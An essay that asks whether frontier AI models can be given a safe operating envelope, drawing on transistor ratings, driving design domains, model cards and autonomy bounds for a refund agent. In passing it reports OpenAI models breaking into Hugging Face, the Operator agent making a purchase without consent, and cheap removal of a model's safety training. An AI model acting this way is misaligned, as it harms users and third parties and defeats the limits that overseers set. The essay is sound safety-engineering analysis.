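# Can Frontier Models Be Given a Specified Safe Operating Envelope?

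## Safe operating areas in electronics and operating domains in driving

An operating envelope for an AI system is a stated set of conditions and a stated bound on how often the system fails under those conditions. The conditions might cover the kinds of input the system receives, how much text it works from, and what it may do without asking a person. Engineers write such specifications for many products, but it is an open question whether anyone can write one for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model accepts almost any text as input, and its developer cannot work out its behaviour from known laws.

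Most of the ideas needed to attempt a safe operating envelope for frontier models already exist in electronics and automated driving. Electronics manufacturers publish the limits within which a component can operate without damage. Developers of self-driving cars state which roads, weather and times of day they designed their systems for.

### The transistor's chart

The safe operating area of a power transistor is the set of combinations of voltage, current and pulse length at which the manufacturer expects the device to work without damage. The data sheet shows it as the area under a line on a graph, with the voltage across the device on the horizontal axis and the current through it on the vertical axis.

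Several limits make up that line. The current limit depends largely on how much current the thin wires joining the chip to its terminals can carry. The voltage limit is the point where the device stops blocking and breaks down. The power limit exists because the device turns power (voltage multiplied by current) into heat, and the junction, the active part of the silicon, must stay below a maximum temperature, commonly 150 or 175 °C. The last limit is secondary breakdown, a failure of bipolar transistors in which the current crowds into one small spot. The spot heats up and the device shorts, even at a total power it could have survived if the current had stayed evenly spread.

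If both axes are logarithmic, each limit is a straight line:

- current: I = I_max
- voltage: V = V_max
- power: I × V = P_max
- secondary breakdown: I × V^α = constant, with α greater than 1, so that the line falls more steeply than the power line

A hypothetical device has limits of 10 A, 100 V and 100 W. A designer who checks only the current and voltage limits might run it at 5 A and 50 V, half of each maximum, but the device would then have to dissipate 250 W, two and a half times its power limit. That limit allows only 2 A at 50 V, or 20 V at 5 A. The device can carry the full 10 A only up to 10 V, and can withstand the full 100 V only up to 1 A. The power limit therefore excludes about two thirds of the current and voltage combinations that the separate maxima seem to allow, and secondary breakdown may exclude more.

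The chart usually has a separate line for each pulse length, with higher limits for shorter pulses, because a short pulse ends before the junction reaches its steady temperature. Suppose the junction of the invented device may reach 150 °C while its case stays at 25 °C. A steady 100 W heats the junction by the full 125 degrees, or 1.25 degrees per watt. In a one-millisecond pulse, the junction might warm by only 0.25 degrees per watt, so the limit would rise to 500 W. The 250 W that would destroy the device in continuous use would then be safe for a millisecond, provided the current stays evenly spread.

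Wallace's *Using MOSFET Safe Operating Area Curves in Your Design* gives real figures that follow the same pattern. Its example is a Texas Instruments MOSFET, a widely used kind of power transistor, with 12 V across it. With its case at 25 °C, the device can carry 7.3 A for 10 milliseconds but only 4.1 A for 100 milliseconds. With the case at 100 °C, only 50 of the 125 degrees remain, and the 10-millisecond limit drops in proportion, to 2.9 A.

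A manufacturer could calculate most of the limits described so far without testing, but hot spots are an exception. MOSFETs suffer from an effect related to secondary breakdown. Under some conditions, a warmer patch of the chip draws more current, which warms it further, until the device destroys itself. Radici's *Power MOSFETs in linear mode* reports that for one device, at 20 V and a 1-millisecond pulse, the thermal calculation allows 60 A but the real limit is around 15 A.

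Barr's *Understanding MOSFET Data Sheets* explains how Texas Instruments finds that part of the line. Its engineers pulse transistors until they fail, at a range of voltages and pulse lengths, and each point on the resulting plot records the failure of a different device. They then lower the measured line by 30 to 40 percent, depending on how much the parts varied. Barr adds that no industry standard governs how these limits are set, and that some competitors publish the actual failure points as their guaranteed limits. Barr is a product marketing engineer at Texas Instruments, and so has an interest in the comparison. Still, it means that two similar-looking charts can include very different margins, and a buyer cannot tell which has more without the failure data.

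### Why engineers trust it

Designers do rely on these charts, and with reason. Five properties of the situation make that possible:

- There are few variables. Voltage, current, pulse length and temperature settle nearly everything.
- Known physics connects the variables, so a few measurements go a long way. From the limits at 10 and 100 milliseconds Wallace calculates one for 20 milliseconds, 6.1 A, with a two-line formula.
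- Units of the same type are nearly identical. Destroying a sample tells the manufacturer about the ones it ships, and it can measure the variation that remains and leave room for it.
- The manufacturer can test to destruction. It knows where failure begins, which is much better than knowing that no failure has turned up yet.
- The circuit designer controls the conditions. Whoever buys the part also picks the supply voltage, the heat sink and the protection circuit.

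Even a chart with all five can go out of date. *Power MOSFET Thermal Instability Operation Characterization Support*, a NASA report, traces a run of failures to a change in design. From 1998 manufacturers redesigned their MOSFETs to switch faster and waste less power when fully on. They largely succeeded, but the changes also enlarged the region where heating increases the current. That region had been small and outside the area of concern, but it now lay inside the safe operating area. Thermal runaway then affected a wide range of devices from more than one manufacturer.

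Two further practices add margin. Derating means running a device below its rated limit to make failure less likely (in data sheets, the word also refers to lowering the limit as temperature rises). Guard-banding means testing a device against a stricter limit than the one claimed for it, so that measurement error does not let a bad part through.

The chart does not give a failure rate. Its line separates safe from unsafe operation, and a designer who stays well below that line treats the chance of immediate destruction as negligible.

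### The driving domain

Most of what endangers a car is outside it, so a car cannot come with a chart of this kind. Developers of automated driving instead limit the surroundings in which a system is meant to operate. The standard vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, the engineering association that also defined the levels of driving automation. *J3016* defines an operational design domain as the set of operating conditions for which the developer specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These conditions can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. One example in the document is a vehicle designed to operate only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

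All the conditions have to hold at once for the feature to work as designed. But a list of separate conditions doesn't rule out unsafe combinations the way the missing corner in the transistor's chart does. For example, the list may allow dusk, light rain and a tight bend individually without showing whether all three are acceptable together. The definition allows a developer to state a joint limit, but it is much harder to know where to set one without a formula like the one for the transistor's power.

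The boundary of an operating domain is also imprecise. SAE International gives the example of a driving feature that needs visible lane markings. If the markings have faded for a short stretch, the feature may continue by following the car ahead, and only a longer gap counts as leaving the domain. The driving system, which the domain is meant to restrict, itself determines when it has left.

What happens next depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, the system asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A typical example is pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

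A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) examines a gap in that definition. Suppose a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in a live traffic lane may be the best it can do, and under SAE International's wording that stop can qualify as the minimal risk condition. The post proposes distinguishing the state the damaged system can reach from the state a working system would have reached with the same car on the same road. Without such a distinction, a system that can only stop in its lane would always count as reaching the minimal risk condition. Anyone who specifies a safe state for an AI system likewise has to define it independently of what that system can do.

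A domain is also a much weaker claim than a transistor's limit. SAE International says that J3016 imposes no requirements, and that a level of automation expresses what the manufacturer intended, since no complete set of tests could verify it. A footnote adds that a domain's limits may reflect business considerations as well as technical ones. Evidence of safety therefore has to come from elsewhere. Guidance from the University of York says a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that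 a system is safe enough for its stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft rules emphasised defining the domain and obliged manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events.

Developers' public descriptions of these domains are not very precise. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum compared the published descriptions of ten commercial systems from three companies. General Motors excluded "rain" for its system, comma.ai excluded "heavy rain", and Tesla excluded heavy rain for most of its features and rain for one of them. None of these exclusions gives a limit in millimetres per hour that a tester could use.

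The same researchers checked 1,500 dashcam images by hand against the written domain of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. They called an image a failure when three versions of the software disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45 degrees, and a pass when they agreed to within one degree. In comma.ai's own two datasets, 31 and 26 percent of the failing images were inside the domain. The researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of passes and failures, and a disagreement shows only that at least one version was wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates on the road. They do show that staying inside a written domain doesn't guarantee correct steering. One image of a hiking trail violated none of the written conditions, though the domain was surely not meant to include it.

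Road conditions also change in ways the developer does not control. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a rolling block by the highway patrol. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then suspended it throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

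Construction is difficult to handle in any operating domain. In one J3016 example, a feature works only on freeways that are not under construction. In another, a vehicle encounters unannounced roadworks within its domain and asks a remote human for a way around them. Both approaches are legitimate, but excluding construction from the domain helps only if the car can recognise it in time. If it can't, the remaining remedy is to exclude that whole class of road, even where there is no construction.

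### The data sheet in machine learning

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed documenting training and test data the way the electronics industry documents components, each of which ships with a data sheet describing its characteristics and recommended use. The proposed datasheet is a list of questions about why the dataset was created, who paid for it, what it contains, how the data were collected, which uses to avoid, and who maintains it. It does not include a counterpart to the chart of a component's safe operating area.

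A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses, the uses its developer considers out of scope, and its measured performance, broken down by relevant groups and conditions. Their examples were a classifier for smiling faces and a system that scored comments for toxicity. For models like those, which did one job, the format showed that error rates can differ a great deal between groups of people, which a single accuracy figure hides.

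Neither document contains anything like a safe operating area. A dataset does nothing by itself, so it has no failure rate. A model card comes closer, because it gives error rates on named test data, sometimes with confidence intervals, and describes the intended use in prose. But the developer does not promise that the measured rates will hold for every use that fits the description. The card also sets no limit on combinations of individually acceptable conditions, and it does not specify what should happen when someone takes the model outside its intended use. It is a useful record of what the developer built and measured, but a customer cannot design to it the way a circuit designer designs to a voltage limit.

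### The form of a rating

A rating is the claim that would fill this gap. For an AI system it would take the following form:

> For conditions in set E, failure event F occurs with probability at most p, at confidence c.

Here E is the set of permitted conditions, F is a precisely defined bad outcome, and p is the highest failure rate the claim allows. The confidence level c describes the testing, not the system. At 95 percent confidence, the test procedure would yield a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty.

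For a transistor, E is the area under the line for a given pulse length and case temperature, and F is the destruction of the device. The chart doesn't give p or c, and designers manage without them. In driving, the operating domain defines E, and the developer's safety case has to cover the rest. All four must be stated for a frontier model, because nobody can assume that its failure rate inside the bounds is close to zero.

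For such a model, all four terms will be open to dispute. E is hard to define partly because a phrase such as "ordinary customer enquiries", like "heavy rain", has no unit and no instrument to measure it. E also names a set of cases without fixing how often each comes up. The transistor's limit applies at every point under the line, whereas p is an average over some mix of cases, so two companies that both stay inside E can see quite different failure rates. F must be defined precisely enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it happened. p needs a unit, because one failure in ten thousand replies is very different from one in ten thousand working days. A small p also takes a great deal of testing to support. c holds only if the test cases resemble the cases that arrive later, which testing alone cannot establish.

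## What can carry a rating: the model, the system or the use

Filling in those four terms requires first deciding what the rating describes. People use a frontier model as part of a larger system, which includes the customer's instructions, the documents and tools the model can access, and the software that connects them. Each use of that system has its own users and its own consequences if something goes wrong.

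Electronics manufacturers rate the component alone. Texas Instruments can rate a transistor without knowing whether it will end up in a radio or a motor controller, because every circuit affects the transistor only through the few quantities that the data sheet limits. The rating also covers only damage to the transistor itself, not any harm to the radio's owner if the transistor fails.

A frontier model differs on both counts. Each use reaches the model mostly as text, which no short list of quantities can summarise, and most of the failures that matter harm people rather than the model itself.

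### A defined use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that nobody can assess a general model for safety until someone has specified what it is for. Most audits of AI systems examine general properties and ignore the operating envelope, which makes evaluating a general model "intractable" because it has so many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf points to aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard method exists for assessing a "generic" vehicle in every domain, and Khlaaf sees no reason why AI should be the first field required to have one. Khlaaf instead proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driving, describing each application in terms such as its users and interfaces, and assessing the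 risks of each intended use separately.

The same paper distinguishes safety from doing what the designer intended. A design requirement for an automated car might be to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might be never to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can fully meet the first requirement while breaking the second. The failure event F in a rating should therefore be defined as an effect on other people or their property, which is hard to do before the use is known.

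Khlaaf also rejects the reliability methods of hardware engineering. Engineers can state a mean time between failures for a valve because valves of the same type fail at random, at a measurable rate. Software failures are systematic, which means they come from a flaw in the design and only a change to the design removes them. Machine learning adds a difficulty because the designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns.

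This is a good reason not to copy hardware failure rates, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate. Suppose a model always misreads dates that put the day before the month. The fault is systematic, but how often it causes a failure depends on how many documents contain such dates. If one document in a thousand does, a company gets one failure per thousand documents, and if half do, it gets five hundred. Because the rate depends on the use, the example strengthens Khlaaf's case for defining the use first.

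Systematic faults also remove the usual benefit of a backup. If two valves fail independently, each once in a thousand operations, both fail together once in a million. But two copies of the model misread the same date, so the second copy does not protect against that error.

Khlaaf's objection does not apply to the safe operating area itself, which is a limit of the design shared by every unit of that type. The thermal runaway brought on by MOSFET redesigns was also a systematic failure. The larger gap in Khlaaf's proposal is that it gives no number for the likelihood of failure. Khlaaf calls estimating that likelihood for AI systems an open problem and leaves it out of scope, so the method helps with E and F but not with p.

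### Facts the model does not have

*AI safety is not a model property*, published by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, reaches a similar conclusion by considering misuse. Its main example is phishing. An email asking someone to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model isn't shown, so the only way to make a model refuse to write all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Similarly, someone producing disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, and that only refusing all bioengineering requests would guarantee that a model didn't help.

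They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more than any single request.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than its title suggests. They limit it mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and several other failures. They also make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Another exception is wrong answers to legal or medical questions, where they think it makes sense to study the model.

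The biology example also sets a very high standard by requiring that a model be *certain* not to help. A rating only has to bound how often a failure happens. Two models that can both be misused may still differ greatly in how much they help, and a customer would want to know that. But the missing context does rule out a rating whose failure event is "assists a crime", because nobody can tell from the model's output whether that event occurred.

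In some cases the system can supply the missing fact. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. The proposal is high-level and offers less than its title suggests, but it fits an operating envelope well because the user's identity becomes one of the conditions in E.

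A system can also block most of what a model could otherwise do. Jeffrey Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) describes a program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it is. This is about as strong as a safety guarantee gets, and it comes entirely from the system. It is of limited help to most buyers of frontier models, because they are paying for open-ended output. Even with only two possible outputs, the harm from a wrong one depends on the use, and would be greater if the labels were "tumour" and "no tumour".

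Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context. O'Keefe adds that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay allows exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They are also partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where to make a change, and retraining a model can make thousands of products safer at once. But it doesn't follow that anyone can state a failure rate for the model on its own, just as a better tyre makes most cars safer but has no crash rate of its own.

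### One ceiling for all AI

The SAFE AI Operating Point, a 2026 proposal from the SAFE AI Foundation, takes the opposite approach to a separate assessment for every use. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe it as an upper bound on capability and autonomy, beyond which humans cannot keep effective control. Both work at the foundation. They write the limit as

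> C ≤ C_max

where C is a system's capability. Nobody should build or deploy a system above C_max, whoever would have access to it. Below the ceiling, their own scheme makes access narrower as capability, autonomy and the possible consequences rise.

The best argument for such a ceiling is that some dangers arise before a model is put to any use. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that a powerful system could do harm during training, before there is a product to certify. If so, assessing each intended use would come too late to prevent that harm.

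A ceiling on capability has no agreed unit, though, and Toh and Jain give no value for C_max. The operating point depends on five dimensions (capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics), which are much harder to combine into a single limit than volts and amperes. Autonomy is a separate problem because it appears in their definition of the ceiling but not in the inequality, and it depends heavily on the system around the model. A system at the lowest level of their autonomy scale only answers direct prompts, while one at a higher level acts for long periods with delegated authority. The same weights could be at either level, depending on what a customer connects them to.

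Even a threshold with a written definition can be hard to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face using a previously unknown software flaw. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported a dispute over whether this had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The threshold's definition refers to finding such flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the attack involved flaws severe enough to count.

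The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed tiers instead of a single ceiling. AI that is weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence would face no requirements, and the tier would rise with the number of those properties that are strong. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits altogether. They prefer to make society more resilient and argue that interventions based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

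A ceiling does not serve as a rating, whatever the merits of these proposals as policy. A system below C_max can still give a patient the wrong dose, and the ceiling does not limit how often this happens.

### Upstream and downstream

Much of this disagreement arises because two traditions use "safety" to mean different things. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls them upstream and downstream. Upstream safety concerns a model's general capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or evading human control, and developers assess it mostly by testing the finished model. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which identifies the hazards of a system in its setting and traces them back to their causes. For example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it works close to frail people, but in a factory the most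 important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance starts.

The two traditions also produce numbers that are hard to compare. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. In upstream tests at the time, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but that acceptability depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely leave out. The downstream rate is also measured over normal operation, while the upstream rate is measured over deliberate attacks.

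They conclude that upstream safety should contribute to downstream safety but remain a separate subject. Sector regulators would oversee uses in their own industries, and national AI regulators would handle direct uses of general models, such as influencing an election, as well as risks that span several sectors.

### The same model in different systems

How much can upstream results reveal about a deployed system? Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

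> B = f(M, S, C)

Here M is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. S is the scaffold, the instructions, memory, tools and user interface around the model. C, which stood for capability above, is now the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. In the paper's example, two medical systems are built on the same weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model first ask about medical history, current medication and allergies. A test of the weights alone would give the same result for both systems.

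To see what existing tests cover, the researchers had two outside coders score 16 benchmarks, or standard test sets, on eight properties of an interaction. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one earned even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model does the task. The eight properties come from research on human-computer interaction, and the researchers accept that a different list would have produced a different audit. The audit doesn't show that tests of harmful output are missing.

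Their experiment bears more directly on ratings. They gave three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of standing instructions. One set was plain. The others told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and explain how to check the answer. Twelve of the questions left out information the model needed. Two coders scored the resulting 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions had produced them.

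On the incomplete questions, the mean scores for helping the user to check the answer were:

| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Claude reached the maximum score with the instructions, but they had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored lower with them than without, although its differences across the four sets of instructions were not statistically significant. Each figure in the table averages only 12 transcripts, and the experiment varied only the instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and helping a user check an answer is quite different from preventing harm. Still, the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is enough to show that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. A company that tests its instructions with one model and then switches to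 another therefore has to test them again with the new model.

The paper also wrongly treats evidence about a model as an upper bound on what a deployed system built from it can achieve. In Claude's own result, the same weights scored 0.42 with plain instructions and 2.00 with better ones. A system can perform better or worse than the bare model, so the model's test score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the system's performance.

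### What stays with the weights

A claim about the model alone can still be true, but it has to hold for every scaffold and context that a customer might choose:

> For every permitted S and C, failure event F occurs with probability at most p.

Very few properties of the model itself are good candidates for a rating. One is the longest input it accepts. A more important one is the lack of a particular dangerous skill, because no wording of a request can draw out an ability the model doesn't have. A rating based on this would still need conditions, since a customer may connect the model to documents or tools that supply what it lacks. Memorised training text and the ability to produce material that is harmful in itself also stay with the weights.

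A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is less durable. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes such preferences from hard limits, which should hold even when someone is trying to get past them. It describes how to put these limits in the training data, the weights, and the surrounding system, and recommends using all three because each fails in different ways.

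Refusals can also disappear when someone modifies the weights. Toh and Jain cite work that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They conclude that an evaluation of published weights does not carry over to versions that other people make by retraining, merging or compressing them. A developer that hosts its model can detect and stop such retraining, so a specification is more likely to remain valid for a hosted model than for a downloadable one.

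Other properties exist only in a particular use. The proportion of wrong answers depends on the questions asked. The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether anyone acts on it, and whether an email is fraudulent depends on who sends it.

### What a developer could specify

A developer that sells one model for thousands of uses cannot run thousands of safety assessments by hand. The car industry has a partial precedent in the "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier analyses independently of its use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit at every wheel, at the rear wheels only, or on the rear axle and at each front wheel. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor.

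They suggest that developers could instead pass on "deviation classes", general ways in which a model departs from what its user intended. Process engineers already use a similar list to look for hazards: something fails to happen, happens when it shouldn't, happens too much, or is the wrong thing. The customer would then work out what each deviation could do in its own application. The researchers call this speculative for general models, because it is often unclear what the model was supposed to do.

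It is clearer for failures that a tester can recognise from the record alone. A model may call a tool that is not on its list, break a required output format, or report a figure that is not in the document it was summarising. Like damage to a transistor, these events can be defined without knowing the final use. A developer could count them and publish a specification containing:

- the exact version of the model, and how long the developer will keep it unchanged
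- the instructions, tools and memory it used in testing, in enough detail for a customer to rebuild them
- how often each deviation occurred, on which test cases, and what made it more frequent
- the few properties it expects to hold in every use, with the evidence for each
- the modifications that make the specification void

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-row reporting template that covers some of the same points. It would replace a claim such as "this model is aligned" with the score of a named model under a named scaffold in a named context, and it allows "not measured" as an answer.

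This specification would be more useful than a model card to a company building a product, but its rates would still come from the developer's test cases. A model that invents a figure in one of every thousand summaries of those cases might do so ten times as often on a customer's scanned invoices. The rating therefore has to describe one version of a model, inside one system, for one stated use. A developer could produce such ratings for a few common products. For other products, the company that runs the system has to define E and F and measure p on its own cases.

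## Writing down the bounds on inputs, context and autonomy

Suppose an online retailer wants a frontier model to handle refund requests by chat. Its manager describes the job as "deal with customers who want their money back, and get a person for the big ones". A tester can't work from that description because it doesn't specify whether customers may write in Spanish or send photographs, how large a refund counts as "big", or whether the agent (the model and the software tools it can operate) sends the money itself. To write down E, the set of permitted conditions, the retailer has to replace each vague phrase with a condition that software or a person can check during the conversation.

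### Inputs

Bounds on conversation length and file type are the easy ones to enforce. Software can count turns, and a chat window with no upload button keeps out photographs. Limiting length is useful because failure rates can rise as a conversation goes on.

Language is harder to specify, because a customer may write in English but paste in a delivery notice in Polish. The retailer could count a message as English only if a language-detection program labels it as English. That rule is clear, but the program will make mistakes, especially on short messages such as "No", which is also a word in Spanish and Italian.

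The source of a text matters as much as its form. Besides the customer's messages, the model receives the retailer's refund policy and the order record, which may contain notes typed by a courier or an outside seller. A rule about the customer's messages doesn't cover those notes, so the retailer has to set bounds for every channel through which text reaches the model.

Topic is the hardest input to bound. For example, a customer might ask for a refund and medical advice in the same message: "This face cream gave me a rash. Can I return it, and should I see a doctor?"

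### Context

Context covers who uses the system, what a mistake costs, which other systems it connects to, and what people do around it. Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing a use of AI:

- **Application:** the field in which the system works, such as finance, health or commerce.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people whose data the system processes and anyone who supervises it.
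- **Vector:** the route through which harm can arise, such as a sensor, the training data, the trained model or the user interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, language, race and other traits, because harm from AI falls disproportionately on some groups.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, money and equipment.

These categories are mainly prompts for finding hazards. Most don't translate directly into limits, but they can expose problems with a limit. For example, an English-only rule makes the agent easier to test by excluding people based on language, which is on Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics. The rule also still admits customers who write English as a second language, and the agent may fail more often for them. The retailer should measure the agent's failure rate for this group separately and give the excluded customers another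 way to get a refund.

Khlaaf also wants the description to specify the human supervisor's role, and lists nine possible ones. A supervisor may be there to correct errors, to be accountable for the outcome, or just to slow the process down. If the retailer's staff approve large refunds to catch errors, they need the order record and enough time to read it. Someone who sees only the agent's summary can take responsibility for the refund but will catch few mistakes.

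The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines deployment context as a use case combined with its environment. For example, an army could use an AI system to transcribe old documents or to help choose targets. The environment is the same, but only the second use is high-stakes. The playbook also recommends checking whether a failure could spread through connected systems. The retailer, for instance, might check whether a refund automatically cancels a delivery or changes a stock count.

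### Autonomy

Bounds on autonomy limit what the system may do before a person checks it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a scheme that joins these bounds to the context. It forms the middle one of three layers of safety checks. It starts from a certified set of world states, which has five dimensions:

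- physical conditions, such as obstacles
- what the sensors can perceive
- circumstances such as the time of day and who is present
- authorisation and policy
- social norms such as privacy

If the current state is outside the set, the system may not act. If it is inside, the system receives an autonomy envelope:

> Envelope(w) = (L, Π, H)

Here w is the system's estimate of the current state, L is its level of autonomy, Π is the set of actions and tools it may use, and H is how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit residents in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is badly lit but still within the certified set, so the robot may use it at limited speed.

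Because the envelope depends on w, it can express a joint limit, as the transistor's chart does. For example, the retailer could allow refunds of up to $200 for established customers and $50 for new ones. The certified set is less flexible. Bensalem and colleagues accept that its five dimensions may interact, but they check each one independently, so a bad combination of individually acceptable conditions could still pass.

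Stix and colleagues' distinction between affordances and permissions is useful for Π. An affordance is a resource through which a system can affect the world, and a permission is an authorisation to use it in a particular way. An agent might have access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts but not to publish them. The playbook recommends removing any affordance the task doesn't need, then limiting permissions on the rest to the minimum. The refund agent, for example, needs to look up orders, but only those of the customer it is talking to.

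Permissions have to be enforced outside the model, as well as given to it as instructions. Stix and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything. If the payment software had required the user's approval, the agent's mistake would not have cost any money.

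The horizon H can be a number of steps or a length of time. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) suggests that developers declare an agent's possible actions, the longest sequence it may take without human intervention, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Regulators could allow sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but the rule could also apply to lesser harms.

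The number T means little until someone decides which actions count. If the refund agent looks up an order six times and pays once, it has taken seven actions, or one if only actions that change something count. Osogami leans towards counting actions with tangible effects but leaves the exact choice open. He also acknowledges that the number of actions does not measure risk directly. One transfer of $200,000 can do more damage than a thousand lookups, so a limit on actions needs to be paired with a limit on spending.

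### A topic has no scale

Unlike voltage, the category "medical question" has no scale. A transistor that survives 50 V should also survive 49 V under otherwise identical conditions. But people will disagree about whether "Is this sunscreen safe for a baby?" is a medical question or a product enquiry, and nobody can say how far it is from the category's boundary.

Bensalem and colleagues want the guarantees in their scheme to weaken gradually as conditions move away from the certified ones. This requires a measure of distance, and they say that no adequate measure yet exists for the meanings that language models handle. Counting the characters that differ between two messages doesn't work. "The parcel has now arrived" and "The parcel has not arrived" differ by one letter but can call for opposite decisions about a refund, while "It never came" looks quite different from the second message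 and means the same thing.

The retailer might use a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, and accept only messages that score at least 0.9 for "refund request". This makes the bound checkable, but the classifier will sometimes misclassify messages. The retailer therefore has to decide whether E contains the messages that really are refund requests or the messages that the classifier accepts. The second definition is better, provided that the tests include the off-topic messages that the classifier lets through, because software can apply it at once. Under the first, nobody can be sure during a conversation whether the rating applies.

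The failure event can sometimes make a topic bound unnecessary. If the rating covers only forbidden refunds, a conversation that turns to medical advice can stay inside E, because the agent can cause that failure only through its refund tool. Covering bad medical advice would require a separate rating.

### Too many combinations to test

Exact bounds still leave an enormous number of cases. Suppose the retailer describes each conversation by ten variables:

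- the reason for the request
- the type of product
- the price
- the days since delivery
- the delivery status
- the payment method
- the customer's earlier refunds
- the length of the conversation
- how complete the customer's account is
- how fluent the customer's English is

Ten variables with five levels each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Ten thousand test conversations could reach at most about 0.1 percent of them. Three more variables would multiply the number of combinations by 125.

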